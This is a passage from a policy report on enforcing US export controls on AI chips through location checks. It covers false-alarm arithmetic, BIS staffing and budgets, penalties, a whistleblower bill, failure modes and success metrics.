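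Suspension could also be slow if several agencies have to discuss each case. GAO has advised BIS to consult the other reviewing agencies before it changes licence conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*. BIS could consult them once, when it writes the standard conditions, and agree with them which failures lead to automatic suspension.

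The Chip Security Act would largely let companies decide when to report a missed check to the government, but they have little reason to doubt a good customer's explanation. The server's operator should therefore report to BIS every failure that lasts 30 days, so that officials can compare the operator's list with the buyer's.

Some inspections end without a clear answer. The Inspector General counted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so inspectors failed to complete a check more than twice as often as they found a violation. The model condition addresses this by requiring the buyer to produce the chips, so they count as missing if the inspector cannot get into the building.

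### Why false alarms matter

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if diversion is rare. Suppose BIS runs a location check on one million exported chips, and the check catches 80% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | If 2% are diverted | If 0.2% are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Real alerts (80% of diverted chips) | 16,000 | 1,600 |
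| False alarms (1% of the others) | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| All alerts | 25,800 | 11,580 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 62% | 14% |

If d is the share of chips diverted, the share of alerts that are real is

0.8d ÷ (0.8d + 0.01(1 − d)).

The check is equally accurate in both columns. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the chips have not been diverted in either case, but the second column has far fewer diverted chips to find. If a scheme deters smugglers, a larger share of its alerts will therefore be false. Officials should expect this and not take it as a sign that the check has stopped working.

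Repeating the test is the least expensive way to reduce false alarms. In the second case, if false alarms were random, only 1% of them would recur, leaving about 100. The 1,600 diverted chips would fail again because they would still be in the wrong place, so 94% of the remaining alerts would be real. But many faults persist, and if half of the false alarms came from broken or stored chips that also failed the second test, only 24% of the remaining alerts would be real.

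BIS can also look for clusters of alerts. If the million chips are in data centres of 3,000 each, an honest site will have about 30 false alarms. If smugglers took the 2,000 diverted chips from four sites, each of those would have more than 400 alerts, and BIS could find most of the diversion with four inspections. Grouping alerts would not catch a smuggler who took six chips from every site, but that would require accomplices at more than 300 sites.

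False alarms also harm honest buyers. According to findings in an amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake or deny them export privileges. A single missed check should therefore lead only to another test. BIS should put a buyer on a watch list only after the buyer has had a chance to explain.

### Staff, budget and penalties

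BIS could not follow up every alert with a visit. It made just over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, covering all kinds of exports, according to the same House findings. At that rate, separate visits for the 11,580 alerts in the second case would take more than eight years. If BIS ran the check that produces these alerts every month, it would also face about 120,000 new false alarms a year.

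The agency has asked Congress for many more staff. The figures for its enforcement unit come from Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, and those for the whole agency from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
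| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* offers the agency $414.2 million, most of what it asked for. The request includes 57 staff to work on leads and prosecutions. If most alerts can be settled from records, these staff would matter more to a location scheme than extra inspectors. The request also includes 38 engineers, who could judge whether a firmware fault explains an alert.

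The scheme runs until 2031, and one year's funding does not guarantee staff for the whole period. GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs each year as part of its budget request. BIS should estimate how many alerts each stage will produce before setting the date for that stage.

Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, argues in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum civil penalty is too low. The current maximum is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters compares this with the limit of about $1.2 million for each violation of the separate rules on arms exports.

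The fixed amount hardly matters for large chip deals. If a smuggler sells 1,000 chips at $50,000 each, for a total of $50 million, the maximum penalty is $100 million. If BIS detects a quarter of smuggling, as Epoch AI guesses, the expected penalty is $25 million, which equals the smuggler's largest likely profit. Even this assumes BIS always imposes the maximum and can collect it from a front company. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the expected penalty as much as doubling the maximum, so a working location check would strengthen the existing penalties without a new law.

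### Paying whistleblowers

A location check can show that chips are missing but not who moved them, which an employee who packed the boxes may know. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would pay such people for information. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, whose Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version that spring, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

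A person of any nationality could report a violation through a secure website, or anonymously through a lawyer. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a press release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, gives 30 days, which does not match the bill as passed. If original information led to a fine, the whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, or $2 million to $6 million on a $20 million fine.

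That is a lot of money for a warehouse worker, and the programme could uncover things that location checks cannot, such as a data centre that secretly rents its chips to a banned customer. But it has several limits:

- The award is a share of a collected fine. A smuggler who goes to prison but pays no fine would bring the whistleblower nothing, and many front companies have no money to pay one.
- Employees of firms that audit the company generally cannot receive an award for what they learn in that work. One exception applies when 120 days have passed since they told the company, which gives a dishonest owner four months to move the chips.
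- A worker who loses a job for reporting could sue in an American court for reinstatement and double back pay. That would help an employee in Texas much more than one in Johor.
- Fines from whistleblower cases would pay for the programme. Until the first of these arrived, BIS would have to pay from its existing budget, and its cases usually take years.

Under the 60-day limit, whistleblowers' reports would also compete with location alerts for the same investigators' time. BIS should use one system for both, so that investigators reading a report about a warehouse also see the missed checks from chips registered there.

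### How a scheme can fail

Each of the following failures could go unnoticed for years unless BIS looks for its signs.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Chips go silent | A site or reseller has more missing chips than its repair records explain |
| Checks exist only on paper | Alerts stay open past their deadlines, or officials close them without evidence |
| Owners know when inspectors will come | Surprise visits find more missing chips than announced ones |
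| Buyers switch from smuggling to remote access | Estimates of smuggling fall while Chinese companies rent more chips abroad |
| BIS keeps postponing stages | Companies still export under terms that should have expired |

A smuggler has no reason to let a chip in China answer a location check. Most diverted chips will stop responding, so a scheme that counted only replies from the wrong place would find almost no diversion. BIS has to treat a long period without a reply as a failed check. It should also require proof before an owner removes a chip from the register as broken or scrapped, because claiming this is the easiest way to explain a missing chip.

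BIS has previously planned checks without carrying them out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports for a check, or roughly one in 14,600. At the time of the audit, 99 of those checks were still open. BIS had not carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

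Because of the delays, specialists had failed to add the Chinese parties to the watch list in 13 cases and to start preliminary investigations in five. Managers learned of the problem only from the audit, partly because their computer system could not warn them about overdue checks. BIS accepted the recommendations, but adding thousands of location alerts to that system before replacing it would be risky. BIS could then test the replacement by asking a cooperative data centre to disconnect ten chips without telling the investigators, and timing their response.

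BIS specialists currently notify the foreign government, the company or both before an inspection, and officers then schedule it through the embassy. BIS needs the government's consent, but it does not need to give the company a week's warning. An agreement with the host country could allow visits within 24 hours to any site where too many chips have missed their checks. If these visits regularly find problems that scheduled ones miss, BIS will know that owners have been preparing for inspectors.

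A move to remote access is harder to detect because every chip may pass its location check. BIS should therefore add up computing power by customer as well as by site. If ten unconnected data centres each rented 11.5 million TPP to the same Chinese company, each would be below the 12 million limit, but the company would have the equivalent of about 7,300 H200s.

Stages can also fail by never starting, as those of the AI Diffusion Rule did. One postponement may be a good-faith response to engineering delays, but repeated postponements cost companies that invested early money. For each stage, BIS should publish the original start date, the current start date and the number of chips exported without protection between the two.

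### Measures of success

BIS should publish four main measures every quarter, with enough detail for outsiders to see when one of them is misleading.

The share of exported chips that passed a recent location check is the easiest measure to calculate. It can be high even when the scheme is failing, because diverted chips are a small part of the total. If 20,000 of a million chips had gone to China and every other chip passed, the share would still be 98%. It also leaves out chips that BIS never registered, including most of those exported before the scheme began. BIS should publish the share by country and by size of buyer, along with the number of chips that owners have removed from the register.

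The time taken to resolve an alert shows whether anyone acts on the checks, but officials can shorten it by accepting every explanation. It also hides difficult cases if BIS counts only closed alerts. If officials close 90 of 100 alerts in two days each, and the other ten, which involve real smuggling, stay open for a year, the average for closed alerts is still two days. BIS should therefore also publish the age of open alerts and have independent auditors re-examine a random sample of closed ones.

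Licence processing time shows whether companies get the reward they were promised. In April 2026 Bloomberg examined how staff shortages could slow AI chip exports, according to CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). But a short processing time may mean that officials are approving applications without reading them, or that buyers with complicated cases have stopped applying. BIS handled more than 45,000 applications of all kinds in 2024, so an agency-wide average would barely reflect chip applications. The most useful figure is the difference in processing time, in calendar days, between chip buyers who meet the security conditions and those who don't.

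Estimated diversion is the measure closest to the purpose of the controls, but also the least certain. Most estimates start from known cases, which increase when enforcement improves. Suppose smugglers divert 400,000 chips in a year and investigators detect a quarter of them, or 100,000. A location scheme then reduces smuggling to 300,000 chips a year and raises the detection rate to half, so investigators find 150,000. An analyst who still assumed that investigators find only a quarter would estimate 600,000 and conclude that smuggling had risen by half.

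BIS therefore needs estimates that do not depend on American investigations. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the Washington research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to likely Chinese users, including universities. The same method could show whether fewer chips are reaching China, at least until buyers stop publishing their purchases. Prices are another independent sign. If smuggled chips become more expensive in China while the same models get cheaper elsewhere, smuggling has probably become harder, although rising Chinese demand could have the same effect.

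Fines are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Kessler reported that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large cases can account for most of such a total. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, but that case concerned chipmaking equipment and cannot be used to estimate how many AI chips reached China. Higher fines do not help companies understand their duties either. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach for exporters has slowed as penalties have risen. A small data centre that has never held an export licence will need that help to tell a network fault from a chip it must report.
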